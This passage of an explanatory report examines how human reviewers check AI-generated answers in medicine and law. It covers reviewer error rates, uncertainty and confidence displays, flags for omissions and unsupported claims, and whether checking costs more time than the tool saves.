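The 45 may be more accurate for a cite-or-abstain system, because its automatic checks should already have withheld answers with obviously poor support, leaving the errors that people find hardest to catch. The checks are still worthwhile. If they removed the 27 wrong answers without apparent support, reviewers would see only the other 27 and would miss about 22 errors instead of 36.

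Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong decisions. CORA's physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which CORA was right, mostly because they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. At the same rate, the reviewers in this example would make wrong decisions in about 67 of the 646 cases with right answers. Adding the 36 errors that got through gives about 103 wrong decisions, compared with 54 if the reviewers had accepted every answer.

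The same thing happened in the study itself, where the physicians made 128 wrong final decisions but would have made only 92 by always accepting CORA's answer. Sánchez describes a similar pattern in a trial with 50 physicians and no citations, where access to GPT-4 hardly changed their diagnostic reasoning scores (76% with it, 74% without), although the model scored 92% on its own.

This is not a good argument for abolishing review. CORA's physicians had to commit to an answer first, which may have made them reluctant to switch, whereas a pharmacist who looks up a dose she doesn't know has no answer to defend. Exam questions also contain all the relevant facts, but a doctor may know something about the patient that was never entered into the system. And the calculation counts all errors equally, although a reviewer may be much better at catching a tenfold overdose than a subtle misdiagnosis.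 But the figures do show that adding a reviewer doesn't automatically make a system safer, and that an organisation has to measure the decisions people make with the system.

### Directing the reviewer's attention

Training reviewers is not enough by itself. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Other researchers have changed what reviewers see, hoping they will check the weakest parts of an answer most closely.

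#### Uncertainty for each step

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in each answer or search the web. One group saw only the answer. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded in red. The fourth group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each.

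People who saw the diagram checked less, although it should have been the most useful because it showed which step to check. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarised the key information.

With the diagram, people checked more selectively, searching the web for about a third of the wrong answers but only about 15% of the right ones. Their final answers were no more accurate (65%, compared with 66% without any scores), and they did not save significant time. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, also without improving accuracy. In every group, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

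The scores in the diagram came from asking the model how uncertain it was, so the design led people to replace some of their checking of outside sources with trust in the model's self-report. A diagram with scores from an entailment check might work better, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not test one.

#### Confidence labels and source labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several simpler indicators on 5,151 US adults who use AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a row of source icons or a combination of these below the answer.

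The indicators had only small effects. On a five-point scale for accuracy, participants rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. They rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 and those labeled low confidence 3.62. The labels, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right, therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Participants saw a static image and could not open any sources, so the experiment measured their impressions, not whether the labels would prompt them to check.

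Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason confidence labels could backfire. Some took "85% confident" as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The interviewees preferred quoted excerpts to bare links because an excerpt shows which part of the source the answer relies on. One said that when she was in a rush, she would probably skip the "extra work" of checking a source.

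People may also overestimate how much they check. In the survey that accompanied the experiment, about 95% of 1,000 AI users said they verify answers at least some of the time. Someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say this, so the survey is compatible with the experiment's finding. But a hospital should not rely on staff reports to learn how often its reviewers open the sources.

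#### Flags for omissions and unsupported claims

With confidence labels, the reviewer still has to find the mistake. The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) points to it. A deposition is a record of a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine in the paper's collection average about 3,760 lines. The prototype uses a language model to list the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers. It then compares the list with an AI-written summary and marks each fact as present, partly present or missing.

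The system also checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary says a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines mention $10 million but not life insurance, so it marks the citation as insufficient and highlights the relevant testimony. The lawyer then decides whether to correct the claim or find a better passage.

The list of missing facts is the more unusual feature. Without it, a lawyer would have to read the whole transcript to find out what the summary left out. But the model that writes the list can also overlook a fact, such as an admission by the witness, and the system will then not report it as missing. Farzi and colleagues have not tested the prototype with lawyers, so it is unknown whether the flags help them find more errors.

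Flags can also make people less careful about whatever isn't flagged. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and included unusually many AI errors. Still, a lawyer might similarly assume that somebody has already checked an unflagged paragraph.

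#### Checks before a reviewer changes her mind

Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems warn users when the search found little, and state whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a reviewer changes her answer. In CORA, physicians had to answer first and rate every citation, but misleading citations still often persuaded them. A further check would probably need a more specific question, such as which sentence rules out the physician's original answer.

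They also propose a better experiment, in which researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only share their subject, and would show some answers without citations. This would test whether apparent support causes people to defer and whether a citation does more good than harm.

### Does checking cost more time than the tool saves?

Suppose a task takes *T* minutes without the tool. With the tool, reading and checking an answer takes *V* minutes, and the person has to do the whole task herself for a share *e* of answers that fail the check. The tool saves time only if *V* + *eT* is less than *T*, or

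*V* < (1 − *e*)*T*.

If a pharmacist needs three minutes to find a dose in a label and 5% of answers fail, the tool saves time as long as checking each answer takes less than 2.85 minutes. Checking an exact quotation should take seconds. A lawyer might need 30 minutes to research a deadline, and if 20% of answers fail, each check must take less than 24 minutes to save her time. She could spend all of that looking for exceptions, amendments and later cases, which is much of the research she would have done anyway.

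The studies above give some idea of *V*, but none of them timed the same work without the tool:

| Study | Work in the session | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Answer a question, rate up to five passages, decide again | 1.3 to 1.9 minutes (estimated in advance) |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Judge an AI answer to a medical question | Up to 3.0 minutes |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | Judge an AI verdict using two documents | Up to 3.7 minutes |

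The last two figures are upper limits because the sessions also included instructions and questionnaires. All three come from tasks using short passages that the researchers gave participants. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that assessing the legal warrant for one question takes 30 to 60 minutes of expert time, which is probably a better guide to how long a thorough legal check takes.

People seem to check less when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. A tool may therefore appear to save the most time on the questions where its users have stopped checking properly. Logs of how often reviewers open the sources, and for how long, would help an organisation distinguish real time savings from skipped checks.

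Some tools save labour without an apparent loss of quality. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support reduced the workload of reading mammograms by 44% compared with the standard practice of having two people read each one. Radiologists with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with such tasks because a radiologist can easily check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

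Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing AI summaries. Highlighting can help reviewers compare a claim with its source faster, but a lawyer still has to search the rest of the transcript for anything the summary missed.
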